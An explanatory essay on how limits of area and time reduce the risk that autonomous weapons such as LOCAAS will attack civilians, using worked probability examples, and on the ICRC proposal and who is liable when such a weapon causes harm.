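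Both sides of the dispute can cite LOCAAS, an American munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of attacking the wrong targets was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. Their concern supports the ICRC's emphasis on area and time. Their decision also supports the American claim that a military can restrain itself without a treaty, though a later administration can reverse a policy more easily than it can leave a treaty.

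Limiting the area a weapon searches reduces the number of things it can mistake for a target. But the chance of at least one false match grows with the number of civilian vehicles the weapon examines. Suppose it wrongly matches one such vehicle in 1,000, independently of the others. In 62 square miles of desert with one civilian vehicle per square mile, the chance of a false match is about 6%. In a single square mile of a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles, it is about 63%. A rule that limited the area without considering the number of vehicles in it could therefore permit the town mission, even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

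A time limit keeps information from going out of date. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States introduced in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship doing 30 knots can travel 9 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves about 270 square kilometres to search. After half an hour it can have travelled 28 kilometres, and the search area is nine times as large, about 2,400 square kilometres. The larger area can also contain more ships that are not the target.

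The same reasoning applies to civilians who return to an evacuated street. Suppose drone footage shows that the street is empty, and families come back at random to collect belongings, once every five hours on average. The chance that somebody arrives is about 39% during a search of two and a half hours, but only 5% if the search is limited to 15 minutes. If a rumour of a ceasefire then brings people back every 15 minutes on average, the chance within the same limit rises to 63%. The limit works only if the commander knows roughly how quickly the place can change, and if the footage was accurate.

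Limits still cap the harm when the commander is wrong, which knowledge cannot do. A drone that flies at 180 km/h and shuts down after 15 minutes cannot get more than 45 kilometres from its launch point, unless the wind carries it farther. This holds even if the enemy feeds it false satellite positions, which could defeat a limit on area by making the drone misjudge the boundary.

Limits on the area and duration of a weapon's use can replace most detailed knowledge of the environment in places that are empty for lasting physical reasons, such as deep water. They work much less well on an evacuated front line, where people can return, and they cannot replace that knowledge in a town. The ICRC's proposal reflects this by also restricting the situations in which a weapon may be used, but a commander still has to establish that a place has no civilians. Cummings's test ranges could help estimate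 how often a weapon makes a false match, but not how many vehicles will be in the area it searches.

If the commander's information is wrong, people in the search area bear most of the risk, because they don't know its boundaries and so cannot leave it or mark their vehicles. Refusing to use the weapon can also shift risk to the army's own soldiers, since the launcher it would have attacked may fire on them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 Pentagon memo on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. That is reasonable for a gun that protects a base from an approaching drone, but a munition that searches near a town protects soldiers while exposing civilians to the risk of its mistakes.

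Civilians harmed by an autonomous weapon may find that nobody is personally liable. A court can convict a commander who sent the weapon into an area he knew was full of people, but a commander who checked carefully, and whose weapon then failed in a way nobody foresaw, has probably committed no war crime. The state that used the weapon may still owe compensation, but the victims would first have to show what the weapon did and why.
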